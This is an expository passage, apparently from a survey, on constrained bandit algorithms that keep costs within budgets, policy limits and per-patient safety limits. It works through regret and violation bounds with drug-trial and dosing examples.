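Q/V_t is the price. Step 4 makes the algorithm pessimistic by adding ε_t to the recorded overspending even when the learner is exactly on the limit. The learner has to know ρ or a lower bound on it. Liu and colleagues note that a learner with a known safe action can estimate a usable value by playing that action for a while.

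With m constraints, the expected regret after τ rounds is at most of order (m^(3/4)/ρ + d)·√τ, up to logarithmic factors. The expected total cost is within the budget ατ at every round τ after some round τ′, which doesn't depend on T.

If the learner knows both drugs' rewards, these settings give the harsh drug to the first patient and the mild one to about the next 550. The long run of B disappears because V_t is tiny at first, so a single play of B pushes the price far above 0.5. The total cost is back within budget after five rounds. But the margins are large, and after 10,000 rounds the learner has earned about 5,760, 240 less than the best mix. Over a million rounds, it earns about 2,400 less than the best mix's 600,000.

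The theorem guarantees much less than this. For one constraint and a slack of 0.2, its formula gives a τ′ of about 3.3 million rounds, and it allows an overspend of up to about 1,800 units before then. With a slack of 0.1, τ′ is about 26 million rounds.

In a simulation based on hospital data, Liu and colleagues assigned patients to six wards, subject to capacity limits, nursing limits and a minimum share of patients for each ward. They used smaller margins than the theorem requires. In one representative run of 10,000 rounds, violations of the three kinds of limit fell to zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. However, the third ward's minimum and maximum shares are both listed as 17.5 percent, which leaves no slack, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

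In another test, with four arms, the algorithm and an earlier pessimistic method both met the limit, and the algorithm had much lower regret. However, no arm in that test had a mean cost above the limit, so it provides little evidence of how well the algorithm prevents overspending.

### Why the queue stays short

The proof tracks half the square of the queue, Q²/2. In one round, this quantity grows by at most Q × (cost − α + ε_t) plus a constant of about 1. The argument then has four steps:

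1. The chosen arm maximizes V_t × estimated reward − Q × cost. It therefore scores at least as well as the policy with slack ρ. Rewards differ by at most 1, so Q × cost is at most V_t higher than under that policy.
2. The policy with slack ρ costs at most α − ρ on average. The expected change in Q²/2 is therefore at most −(ρ − ε_t)·Q + V_t, plus the constant.
3. Once the margin has shrunk to ρ/2, the first term is at most −ρQ/2. If Q is above about 4V_t/ρ, the queue then falls by at least ρ/4 per round on average. This keeps it from growing much beyond 4V_t/ρ, which is about 3.3√t.
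4. The actual overspending is at most the queue minus all the margins added to it. Those margins add up to about 4.9√t, so they eventually outgrow the queue, and the expected overspending falls to zero.

Without slack, step 2 would have no negative term, and nothing in the argument would pull the queue back down.

In the proof, 1/ρ enters the regret through two terms. The margins reduce the reward by up to ε_t/ρ per round, for a total of about 4.9√τ/ρ. A larger V_t would give reward more weight but lengthen the queue, so Liu and colleagues make V_t proportional to ρ to keep the queue shorter than the sum of the margins. This choice adds another term of order √τ/ρ to the regret.

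### What "zero violation" covers

In Liu and colleagues' theorem, zero violation refers to the expected signed total up to round τ. They write that the constraint holds with probability one after τ′, but it constrains an expectation, so a particular run can still be over budget.

A separate result covers individual runs. With one constraint, the probability that the actual total is over budget at round τ falls at least as fast as e^(−ρ√τ/50), up to a constant factor. For a slack of 0.2, the proof applies only after about 150 million rounds, by which point this probability is negligible.

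Both results assume the learner sees the costs before it chooses. Liu and colleagues have a variant for ordinary bandit feedback, which assumes that costs are also linear in d features and estimates them optimistically. Expected overspending still falls to zero, but the time this takes grows with log²T, because the learner also has to make up for costs it underestimated. For two arms and a slack of 0.2, the bound guarantees zero overspending at the end only in runs longer than about five billion rounds.

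If the learner knows the costs in advance, it can avoid overspending in expectation without any margin. *Combinatorial Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the learner may play several arms at once and only the rewards are unknown. For example, a manager may know how many hours each worker can take on but not how accurate their work will be. The paper's algorithm, UCB-LP, solves a linear program in every round with optimistic reward estimates and the true constraints. Every policy it uses therefore satisfies the limits, and the expected signed violation is never above zero, even in the first round.

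UCB-LP needs no slack, and its regret grows only with log T if the best solution of the program beats the alternatives by a fixed gap. If the only constraints are minimum shares of plays for each arm, the regret stays below a constant, because the required plays keep providing data on every arm. The actual totals can still exceed the limits because UCB-LP draws its arms at random.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also give a faster algorithm, UCB-PLLP, that replaces the linear program with a queue and a shrinking margin. It needs slack, and its regret is of order √T, but it makes overspending in an individual run unlikely. The probability that the total is over any given limit at round τ is at most of order e^(−ρ√τ). This bound is weak in the first rounds, when it is close to 1 or above it.

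### When the learner doesn't know the slack

A learner can use some early rounds to look for a policy with slack. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues do this with two learning algorithms. One looks for policies with low costs, and the other puts weight on the constraint that is hardest to meet. The search ends once the learner has underspent by clearly more than chance and the algorithms' errors could explain. With high probability, the estimate of the slack is then between ρ/2 and ρ.

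From then on, the learner mixes this cautious policy with a more ambitious one, using enough of the cautious policy to stay within every limit even under pessimistic cost estimates. With high probability, all violations therefore happen during the search, and the total positive violation stays below a constant however long the learner plays. The constant is large, of order 1/ρ⁴. For a slack of 0.2 and a confidence parameter of 5 percent, the bound on the search length exceeds 500 million episodes.

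In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Guaranteed Revenue per Arm*, Baudry, Merlis and colleagues (2024) avoid a separate search by switching between pessimism and optimism. Their example is a platform that must guarantee every content creator a minimum revenue. A creator who is guaranteed 0.1 per round and earns 0.5 per showing on average needs 20 percent of the showings. The slack is the share of showings left after all creators have received what they need.

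The platform doesn't know what a showing earns. If it uses the low end of each creator's confidence interval, it assigns more showings than necessary and protects everyone, but the shares may add up to more than 100 percent. The algorithm, SPOC, uses these pessimistic shares when they fit within 100 percent. Otherwise it uses the high ends, which give smaller shares that almost certainly fit if the guarantees are achievable. A standard bandit algorithm fills the remaining showings.

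In one of their experiments, two creators need 50 and 33 percent of the showings, which leaves a slack of 17 percent. The pessimistic shares fit once the low estimates are within about 17 percent of the true means. In general, when the slack is ρ, the estimates become precise enough after on the order of 1/ρ² rounds. Until then, the shortfall grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so it reaches about 1/ρ. Baudry and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with other constants that depend on the problem. If the slack is zero, the pessimistic shares never reliably fit, and the shortfall grows like √T.

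These bounds are for positive violation. SPOC achieves them, but its regret is of order √T because it keeps giving some creators more showings than they need. An algorithm that always uses the optimistic shares has constant regret if every creator has a guarantee, but its violation is of order √T. Baudry and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation below order √T on all such problems.

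The trade-off disappears if later showings can make up for earlier shortfalls. Baudry and colleagues analyse a learner that estimates the required shares in two early phases, then meets the guarantees, and finally maximizes revenue. If there is slack, its expected total shortfall goes to zero as T grows, and its regret, measured the same way, stays below a constant.

### When there may be no slack at all

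If no policy stays strictly below the limit, the learner can't cancel its overspending, but it can still keep it small. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* gives an algorithm that doesn't need such a policy. When the distribution of costs stays the same, its regret and positive violation both grow no faster than about √T.

In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) get a similar result for a learner that chooses a point, such as a set of spending levels, and then sees the full loss and constraint functions for that round. Earlier methods for this problem had violation bounds of order √T/ρ, which become useless as the slack ρ approaches zero. Yu and colleagues subtract a small amount from the queue of recorded debt in every round, whereas Liu and colleagues add a margin to it.

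Forgiving some of the debt keeps the price from growing without bound when no policy can bring the queue down. But the forgiven debt still counts as overspending, so the amounts forgiven have to be small. Yu and colleagues choose these amounts so that the expected regret is of order √T and the expected signed violation is of order √T·log T. They prove similar bounds that hold with high probability in individual runs.

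A better algorithm could not bring the overspending to zero in general. Aggarwal studies learners that see only a noisy measurement of how far their chosen action is from the limit, and that don't know any action strictly within it. If such a learner's regret is at most of order √T on every problem, its expected overspending on some problem must be at least of order √(T·log T). For 10,000 rounds, that is about three times √T. This holds even if savings can offset overspending, only the final total counts, and the learner knows an action exactly on the limit. A learner that instead keeps its overspending to order √T must have regret proportional to T on some problem.

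## Per-round limits on a randomized policy's average cost

If the limit applies to the policy's mean cost, a learner that knows one arm with a mean cost strictly below the limit can meet it in every round, so it doesn't have to exceed the limit early and compensate later. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that meets the limit in every round with high probability.

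In every round, the learner must choose a mixed policy with a mean cost of at most α. The learner knows one safe arm and its mean cost c₀, which is below α. The safe arm could be the null arm or a company's current practice. The comparator is the best mixed policy that meets the limit.

### The first round

Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the learner has to allow for a mean cost of 1 for any arm it has never played. If the untried arms get a total probability of p and the safe arm gets the rest, the policy's mean cost is at most p + (1 − p)c₀. This is within the limit as long as

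p ≤ (α − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

With α = 0.2 and a safe arm with a mean cost of 0, the untried arms can have a total probability of up to 20 percent, regardless of their number. This maximum falls to 11 percent if the safe arm's mean cost is 0.1, and to 1.2 percent if it is 0.19. If the safe arm's mean cost were exactly 0.2, no probability would be left for exploring untried arms.

As the learner collects data, it can play a promising arm more often. Suppose the safe arm is the mild drug A (reward 0.5, no cost), and a new drug C has mean reward 1 and mean cost 0.4. The best policy gives C to half the patients. The table shows how quickly a cautious learner approaches this policy over 10,000 rounds if the sample averages equal the true means.

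| Plays of C so far | Round | Highest plausible mean cost of C | Allowed probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 100 | about 480 | 0.83 | 24% |
| 400 | about 1,500 | 0.61 | 33% |
| 1,600 | about 4,800 | 0.51 | 39% |
| 3,760 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 43% |

The learner never exceeds the limit, but it plays C about 1,240 fewer times than the best policy would and earns about 620 less, out of 7,500. It also leaves a quarter of the permitted cost unused. Over a million rounds, it would earn about 9,100 less, out of 750,000.

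### The algorithm

Pacchiano and colleagues call their algorithm OPLB, for "optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit". In the version for K separate arms, each round goes as follows:

1. For every arm, compute the average reward, the average cost and the confidence radius.
2. Estimate the arm's cost as its average plus the radius, and its reward as its average plus M times the radius, where M is greater than 1.
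3. Find the mixed policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost of at most α.
4. Draw an arm from this policy, play it and record the result.

Step 3 solves the same linear program as the optimistic algorithm for total budgets, but with pessimistic cost estimates. With one constraint, at least one optimal solution mixes at most two arms, so the learner can compare every arm and every pair of arms (4,950 pairs for 100 arms).

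If the true means lie within their confidence intervals, every policy that passes step 3 meets the limit. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's policy meets the limit in every round.

### Why the reward bonus has to be larger

With an ordinary bonus (M = 1), a learner that is cautious about costs may never try a good arm. Suppose the learner knows the null arm and a familiar arm with mean reward 0.5 and mean cost 0.4. With α = 0.2, it can play the familiar arm half the time and earn 0.25 per round on average. A new arm has the same mean cost but a mean reward of 0.8, so playing it half the time would earn 0.4.

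The learner doesn't have this information. It must treat the new arm's cost as 1, so it can play that arm at most 20 percent of the time. Even with the highest possible reward, 1, that policy would earn only 0.2 per round. The learner therefore keeps playing the familiar arm and loses 0.15 in every round, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds.

A larger bonus prevents this. The new arm's reward lies between 0 and 1, so we can treat its average as 0.5 and its radius as 0.5. With M = 11, its estimated reward is 6, and playing it 20 percent of the time looks worth 1.2 per round. The learner tries it, and the bonus shrinks as it collects data.

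Pacchiano and colleagues find how large M must be by comparing the algorithm's choice with a diluted version of the best policy. Let w be the average confidence radius of the arms, weighted by the probability that the best policy plays each one.

1. The best policy's true cost is at most α, so its estimated cost is at most α + 2w. The sample averages can be too high by w, and the algorithm adds another w.
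2. Mixing the best policy with the safe arm brings the estimated cost down to α. The best policy keeps a share of at least (α − c₀)/(α − c₀ + 2w) in this mixture.
3. The mixture can earn less than the best policy, but the larger bonus raises its estimated reward. With M = 1 + 2/(α − c₀), the bonus always makes up for the loss.
4. The algorithm picks a policy with an estimated reward at least as high as the mixture's, and so at least as high as the best policy's true reward.

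For example, if w = 0.05 and the safe arm costs nothing, the best policy's share of the mixture is at least two thirds. If the best policy earns 1 per round, the mixture might earn only 2/3, but the bonus adds at least 1/3.

In their 2024 extension, Pacchiano and colleagues reduce M to 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(α − c₀), where r₀ is the safe arm's mean reward. Mixing the best policy with a safe arm loses less reward when r₀ is high, so a smaller bonus is enough. With α = 0.2, M is 11 if the safe arm is the null arm and 6 if it is the mild drug.

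### What the guarantee costs

The regret for K arms is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(α − c₀))·√(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. The square root is the same as in an ordinary bandit problem, and the factor in front is the price of meeting the limit in every round. If the safe arm is close to the limit, the learner can explore only rarely and needs a large bonus, which also makes it spend longer on arms that turn out to be bad.

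The full formula has large constants. With two arms, the mild drug as the safe arm, and a 5 percent chance of failure, it gives about 26,000 for 10,000 rounds, which is more than any policy could earn in that many rounds. It gives about 305,000 for a million rounds and about 3.4 million for 100 million. In the trial with drugs A and B, where the best mix earns 0.6 per round, 3.4 million is about 6 percent of the best policy's reward over 100 million rounds.

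If each arm has d known features, and its mean reward and mean cost are weighted sums of those features, playing one arm also gives information about others. The regret bound then has d√T in place of √(KT), so it doesn't depend on the number of arms. Finding the policy in step 3 can be much harder in this version. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2023) point out in *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* that this step requires solving a non-convex problem in every round, and they develop alternatives that need only convex optimization, for which efficient solvers exist.

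The learner has to know which arm is safe, but it can estimate that arm's cost by playing it repeatedly. Pacchiano and colleagues' procedure for this takes between 8 ln(T²)/(α − c₀)² and 32 ln(T²)/(α − c₀)² rounds. With a gap α − c₀ of 0.2 and a planned run of T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,700 to 14,700 rounds, so the estimation alone could use up the whole run.

In a simulation with four arms, the 2020 algorithm met the limit, and its regret grew as the researchers lowered α towards the safe arm's cost. But the arm with the highest reward also had the lowest cost of any arm except the safe one, so the simulation did not test the harder case where the arms with the highest rewards also have the highest costs.

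Some dependence on the gap α − c₀ is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, in long enough runs, every algorithm that meets the limit has regret on some problem of at least the larger of

√((K − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r₀)/(21(α − c₀)²).

The second term comes from comparing two problems that differ only in whether one arm's average cost is above or below the limit. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/(α − c₀)² plays of that arm, and those plays are wasted if its cost is above the limit. With four arms, a million rounds and r₀ = 0.5, the first term is about 64. The second is about 240 when α − c₀ is 0.01, but less than 1 when it is 0.2.

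For moderate gaps, this result leaves open whether √T must be multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap, as it is in the upper bound. The √T/ρ lower bound by Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues in the previous section shows that it must, because that bound also covers a learner with no violation. Bollini and colleagues cite it as proof that the factor is necessary.

### Changing rewards and repeatable runs

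The same kind of guarantee is possible when an adversary chooses the rewards, provided that each arm's cost distribution stays the same. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, give an algorithm for this case called SOLB. Instead of adding a bonus to make up for cautious cost estimates, it separates ambition from caution:

1. A learning algorithm for adversarial rewards proposes a mixed policy that meets the limit, up to a tiny tolerance, under optimistic cost estimates.
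2. SOLB computes the proposal's pessimistic cost, u.
3. If u is above α, SOLB mixes in the known safe policy with weight (u − α)/(u − c₀), which brings the pessimistic cost down to exactly α.

In the first round, u is 1, so with α = 0.2 and c₀ = 0, the safe policy gets a weight of 0.8. This leaves 20 percent for exploration, as before. After 400 plays of drug C in the earlier example, C's mean cost could still be as low as 0.19, so the proposal may be to play C every time. SOLB would then reduce C's probability to about 33 percent, as in the table.

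Genalti and colleagues measure losses, which we can read as 1 minus the reward. One part of their regret bound grows with the difference between the safe policy's losses and the best policy's, and the other part grows with the best policy's total loss. If the safe policy is nearly as good as the best one in every round, the first part is small, which fits the factor 1 − r₀ in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound.

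Genalti and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (D/ρ)·√T + √(ωT), where D is the typical difference in loss between the safe and best policies and ω is the best policy's average loss. In their upper bound, 1/ρ multiplies both parts, but they suspect a better analysis could remove it from the second. Their proof also includes a term of order K/ρ⁶ that doesn't grow with √T. For two arms and a slack of 0.2, this term is about 31,000, so the guarantee is only useful for very long runs.

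Bollini and colleagues (2026) also require the algorithm to be replicable. If two laboratories run it with the same random seed on different patients from the same population, it should choose the same sequence of policies in both, except with some small probability q. Ordinary algorithms fail this requirement because slightly different data lead to slightly different policies.

Their algorithm, DEBORA-H, rounds its estimates to a grid whose position depends on the shared seed, so small differences in the data usually don't change the rounded values. It also changes its policy only when some arm's play count has doubled, which happens at most about 28 times for two arms and 10,000 rounds. A bad policy could therefore stay in use for thousands of rounds. To prevent this, DEBORA-H mixes in a known safe policy, much as SOLB does.

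DEBORA-H meets the limit in every round with high probability, and its regret still grows as √T. But its regret bound is larger than Pacchiano and colleagues' by a factor of about mK²/q, which is about 1,000 for one constraint, ten arms and q = 0.1.

### The same mix as under a total budget

In the trial with drugs A and B, every play of B costs 1, so the pessimistic estimate is correct from the start. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm gives B to each patient with probability 0.2, beginning with the first.

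The policy limit thus prevents the algorithm from using much of the budget early. But the best mix is the same as under a total budget, so about 2,000 of the 10,000 patients still get the harsh drug, and Chen and colleagues' objection still applies. If safety has to hold for each patient, choosing those 2,000 at random doesn't protect them.

Pacchiano and colleagues argue that a learner has to randomize to try new arms safely, but this explains very few of the harsh treatments. After about 150 patients, about 30 of them given B, the whole confidence interval for B's mean cost is above 0.2, which is enough to classify B as over the limit. The learner gives B to nearly 2,000 more patients only because each of those treatments adds half a cure on average, though each also causes one injury.

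The best reply to Chen and colleagues is that every patient faces the same risk before the draw, and that such a lottery is acceptable if the harms are small and interchangeable. This is plausible for the company sending app notifications. A customer who gets 500 notifications, each with a 20 percent chance of being annoying, will get about 100 annoying ones, and so will most other customers. No single notification does much harm, and to the company, one customer who turns notifications off is much like another. The reply is less plausible for the trial, because each patient gets only one draw and one patient's cure does not make up for another's injury.

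## Per-round limits on each action and each outcome

When treatments are chosen at random, a limit protects each patient only if it applies to the drug the patient actually gets or to the harm it actually causes.

### Why a learner can't avoid every unsafe play

Suppose a learner knows that the mild drug A (reward 0.5, no cost) is safe, and a new drug arrives that cures everyone but injures either nobody or everybody. The learner sees the same data in both cases until it gives someone the new drug, so the probability that it ever tries the drug must also be the same. If the learner must avoid all unsafe plays with probability 95 percent, it can try the new drug with probability at most 5 percent. If the drug is harmless, the learner's expected regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at least 4,750, and it grows in proportion to T.

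A learner with no known safe arm is even worse off, because its first play may already break the limit. Stradi and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no learner can stay safe in every round and also have regret that grows more slowly than T, even in simple bandit problems. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove more generally that a learner that must never break the limit needs a starting set of safe actions, and that its regret still grows in proportion to T if playing those actions reveals too little about the others.

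A designer therefore has to accept some unsafe plays or assume that playing one action gives information about others.

### Doubly optimistic play

Chen and colleagues accept some unsafe plays and try to keep them rare. Their algorithm plays every arm once and then repeats three steps:

1. For each arm, compute the lowest plausible mean cost and the highest plausible mean reward.
2. Keep the arms whose lowest plausible mean cost is at most α.
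3. Among these, play the arm with the highest plausible mean reward.

An unsafe arm passes step 2 only while the learner has little data on it. The best safe arm almost always passes, because its lowest plausible cost is almost always below its true mean cost.

The regret in each round is the larger of the reward loss and the excess cost,

max(r* − r(a_t), c(a_t) − α),

where r* is the mean reward of the best safe arm. With α = 0.2, each play of the harsh drug B (reward 1, cost 1) adds 0.8, although B cures more patients than A. Each play of the null arm adds 0.5. An arm that earns 0.1 less than the best safe arm and is 0.3 over the limit adds 0.3. Extra cures can't offset extra harm under this measure, and very safe rounds can't offset unsafe ones.

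The number of plays needed to rule out an unsafe arm depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how quickly outcomes with a mean of p rule out a mean of q. If an unsafe arm has at least as high a mean reward as the best safe arm, the algorithm plays it about ln T / d(c(a), α) times at most, plus terms that grow more slowly. For B, the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6, and ln 10,000 is about 9.2. The leading term is therefore about 6 plays, compared with 2,000 in the best plan under a total budget.

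Arms closer to the limit take longer to rule out, but each play of them does less harm. The table gives the leading term for α = 0.2.

| Arm's mean cost | Unsafe plays, T = 10,000 | Unsafe plays, T = 1,000,000 | Total excess cost, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 62 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 327 | 490 | 33 |
| 0.21 | 10,000 (never ruled out) | about 45,000 | 100 |

The slower-growing terms matter in short runs. With the algorithm's actual confidence intervals, the learner plays B 10 times in 10,000 rounds and 14 times in a million. Five of those plays fall within the first 22 rounds. The later ones happen because the intervals widen slightly over time, so B occasionally looks plausible again.

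Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in long runs. Any algorithm that plays inferior arms only rarely on every problem of this kind must play B at least about ln T / ln 5 times. For an arm that is both unsafe and less rewarding than the best safe arm, the upper and lower bounds can differ by up to a factor of two.

### Simulations with unsafe arms

Chen and colleagues compared this algorithm with Agrawal and Devanur's method for total budgets and the pessimistic algorithm from the previous section, both of which choose mixed policies. The test had four arms, 50,000 rounds and a limit of 0.5. The arms' mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and their mean rewards in the first version had the same values.

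In that version, always playing the third arm earns 0.5 per round, and so does an even mix of the second and fourth arms. The mix meets a policy limit, but half of its plays are unsafe. The policy-based methods settled on either the third arm or the mix more or less at random, so their average number of unsafe plays grew in proportion to time.

The second version raised the third arm's reward to 0.6, which made it the single best choice for all three methods. The doubly optimistic algorithm played the unsafe arm about 550 times, close to the leading term's prediction of 537. The policy-based methods played it at least 8,000 times. They explored much more because they had to rule out many mixtures as well as single arms. These results are stronger evidence than those from the first version, where the safe arm was not the best choice for the policy-based methods.

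Another simulation used results from a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis:

| Dose | Share of patients who improved | Share with infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% |

With a limit of 21 percent on infections, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. The leading term of the bound on the number of patients given an unsafe dose is 81 ln T, where T is the total number of patients. In simulations with 50,000 patients, this is about 880 patients, or 1.8 percent, and the algorithms stayed well below it. For a trial with 1,000 patients, it would be about 560, so the bound is a weak guarantee for a trial of ordinary size.

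A slightly lower limit of 20 percent would have made the count of unsafe plays much higher, because the 150 mg dose exceeds that limit by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues expected to need runs of 100,000 rounds to reduce that dose to less than about a third of plays. They prefer their regret measure to a count of unsafe plays because the count can be very large when the excess is too small to detect.

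### Ending unsafe plays for good

The doubly optimistic algorithm never stops returning to B, but it does so less and less often. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows that a learner can keep the expected number of unsafe plays below a constant, however long it runs, if it may also discard some safe arms.

In the simplest version, a safe arm never causes harm, and the learner drops an arm after its first injury. Each faulty arm then injures at most one patient. If an arm injures one patient in a hundred, the learner needs 100 plays on average to discover the fault.

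When some harm is acceptable, the learner compares how likely an arm's record would be if its mean cost were α with how likely it would be if its mean cost were α − ε. It drops the arm once the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is at least 1/q, where q is the acceptable probability of dropping an arm whose mean cost is α − ε or less. With α = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, each injury doubles the ratio, each patient without an injury multiplies it by 8/9, and the threshold is 20. The learner drops B after five injuries in a row, and drops an arm with a mean cost of 0.3 after about 25 plays.

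The learner also drops some safe arms. With these settings, it eventually drops any arm with a mean cost above about 0.145, even though the limit is 0.2. If the best safe arm is among them, the learner loses reward in every later round. Because this can happen, the logarithmic lower bound does not apply to the method. That bound covers only algorithms that eventually favour the best arm on every problem.

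Castellano and colleagues suggest running their test alongside any other bandit algorithm, which then chooses among the arms that remain. Losing a good drug may be acceptable for a hospital with several similar ones, but it could be a serious mistake if only one drug is much better than the rest.

### Stepping outward from a safe dose

With high probability, a learner can avoid every unsafe play if it can predict the effects of larger steps from small steps away from a safe action. Suppose the action is a dose between 0 and 1, and the mean cost is the dose times an unknown slope of at most 1. If the limit on the mean cost is α = 0.2, every dose up to 0.2 is safe whatever the slope is. If the true slope is 0.4, the highest safe dose is 0.5.

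The learner starts by giving patients a dose of 0.2 and measuring the cost. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the learner allows for three standard errors, the highest plausible slope after 25 patients is 0.7, so it can raise the dose to 0.29. If it instead keeps every patient on the starting dose, it can raise the dose to 0.36 after 100 patients or 0.42 after 400. Raising the dose speeds this up, because one patient on twice the dose provides as much information about the slope as four patients on the original dose.

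*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) extends this idea to actions with d features. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from a small region that is safe for every possible value of the unknown parameters. It then keeps a set of plausible parameter values, considers only actions that are safe for all of them, and plays the one that would be best under the most favourable of those values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true parameters in every round, so every action in the run is within the limit.

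The regret guarantee depends on where the best action lies. If it is below the limit by a known margin, a short first phase is enough to show that it is safe, and the regret is of order √T. Halving either the margin or the width of the starting region makes the required first phase about four times as long. If the best action is exactly on the limit, like the dose of 0.5 above, Amani and colleagues can guarantee only regret of order T^(2/3). Sridharan and Yoo later reached √T for linear limits without needing a margin, but their learner sees noisy costs directly and learns after each round what every action would have lost.

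This approach doesn't help with a list of unrelated drugs, because a small dose of one drug gives no information about another. The approach also depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. If toxicity rises sharply above some dose, a learner that fits a straight line may choose a higher dose that it wrongly calculates to be safe.

### Limiting the cost that occurs

The action limit still allows bad individual reactions, because it covers only mean costs. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, use this to argue for tolerating small violations, since a mean slightly above the limit adds little harm when reactions vary a lot. Someone who cares about individual reactions could draw the opposite conclusion and limit the realized cost instead.

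Dragazis and Pacchiano do this for a learner that chooses a dose z between 0 and 1 after seeing d features of the patient, such as blood pressure and test results. The realized cost is

g(z) × (c + noise),

where c is the mean cost of a full dose for that patient. The function g is a known dose–response curve that rises from 0 to 1. A larger dose therefore increases the spread of reactions as well as their mean. The reward has the same form.

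To keep the realized cost within α with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner chooses a dose for which

g(z) × (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ α.

Here κ bounds the size of the noise, and the term containing it allows for unusually bad reactions. Since c is unknown, the learner uses its highest plausible value. If the treatment looks beneficial under the most favourable reward estimate, the learner then picks the highest dose that meets the condition. Otherwise it gives no dose.

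For the earlier drug, whose full dose has normally distributed toxicity with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the condition permits 45 percent of a full dose when g(z) = z, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. If the learner initially knows only that c is at most 1, it starts at 16 percent and gradually increases the dose. The earlier calculation allowed 55 percent because it used the exact normal distribution, whereas Dragazis and Pacchiano's condition must also cover other kinds of noise. If the noise is normal, only about 0.7 percent of patients exceed the threshold at the 45 percent dose.

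The learner doesn't need a separately specified safe arm, since a dose of zero has no cost. A tiny dose is also as informative as a full one, because dividing the observed cost by g(z) gives c plus noise of the same size at every dose. This relies on the strong assumption that noise in the observed cost shrinks in proportion to g(z). A real blood test has some measurement error that doesn't shrink with the dose, so the effect of a tiny dose could be impossible to detect.

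Under these assumptions, the regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order for linear rewards. The bound doesn't depend on δ, because the comparator must leave the same allowance for bad reactions. In the example, the comparator also gives 45 percent of a full dose, so even a learner with no regret earns less than half the reward available under a limit on the mean.

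Dragazis and Pacchiano ran the simulations mentioned earlier on data with 5 and 10 features. The violation rates were 0.02 percent compared with 13 to 24 percent, and the gap was widest at the lowest threshold.

The researchers had no large medical dataset, so their other test used records of lithium-ion batteries. The current took the place of the dose, the change in voltage was the reward and the temperature was the cost. A language model turned the previous five records into 2,048 features. They fitted a linear model to about 100,000 records and treated it as the truth when they ran the algorithm on the rest. The test shows that the method can handle many features, but it doesn't cover costs that aren't linear in those features.

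### Confidence in one round or in the whole run

Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, object to guarantees that each round, taken separately, is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Over T rounds, such guarantees allow about δT unsafe rounds. They argue informally that a learner could ignore the safety limit and still meet such a guarantee, because ruling out the unsafe arms takes far fewer than δT plays.

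The limit applies to each round, so a learner can't make all its unsafe plays at the start, but it can spread them out at random. Suppose δ is 0.05, and the learner knows that A is safe and tries an unknown drug with probability 0.05 in each round. No round has more than a 5 percent chance of an unsafe play. If the drug is B, the learner will have tried it about ten times after 200 rounds, which is enough to rule it out. The impossibility result at the start of this section doesn't apply, because the per-round guarantee allows the unsafe plays that learning requires.

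Hou and colleagues instead require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice in the whole run be safe. One way to achieve this is to divide δ among the rounds.

For limits on mean costs, this stricter requirement is often easy to meet because the learner is uncertain about a few fixed numbers, and one set of confidence intervals can cover them in every round, as in Safe-LUCB. Realized costs are harder to control because every patient adds new noise. The table shows the effect of this noise for the drug with normally distributed toxicity, assuming that the learner knows the mean toxicity.

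| Requirement | Permitted dose | Patients above the threshold, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost within the limit | 100% | 5,000 |
| Each patient within the limit with probability 95% | 45% | about 70 |
| All 10,000 patients within the limit with probability 95% | 29% | almost certainly none |

For a million patients, the permitted dose falls only slightly further, to 26 percent. Most of the reduction comes from the requirement to protect every individual.

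Hou and colleagues consider a social media influencer who posts several advertisements a day. The risk of a set of advertisements is the sum of the variances of their rewards, and this sum must stay below a limit. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and small enough sets are known to be safe from the start. The algorithm, PASCombUCB, finds the most promising set that might be safe, splits it into smaller sets that are almost certainly safe, and posts those one after another. It needs fewer splits as it learns the variances.

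The safety checks add regret of order ln(1/δ)/gap², where the gap is the smallest distance between any set's variance and the limit. This term doesn't grow with T if δ is fixed. Reducing δ from 5 percent to five in a million only about quadruples it. But if δ shrinks exponentially with T, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

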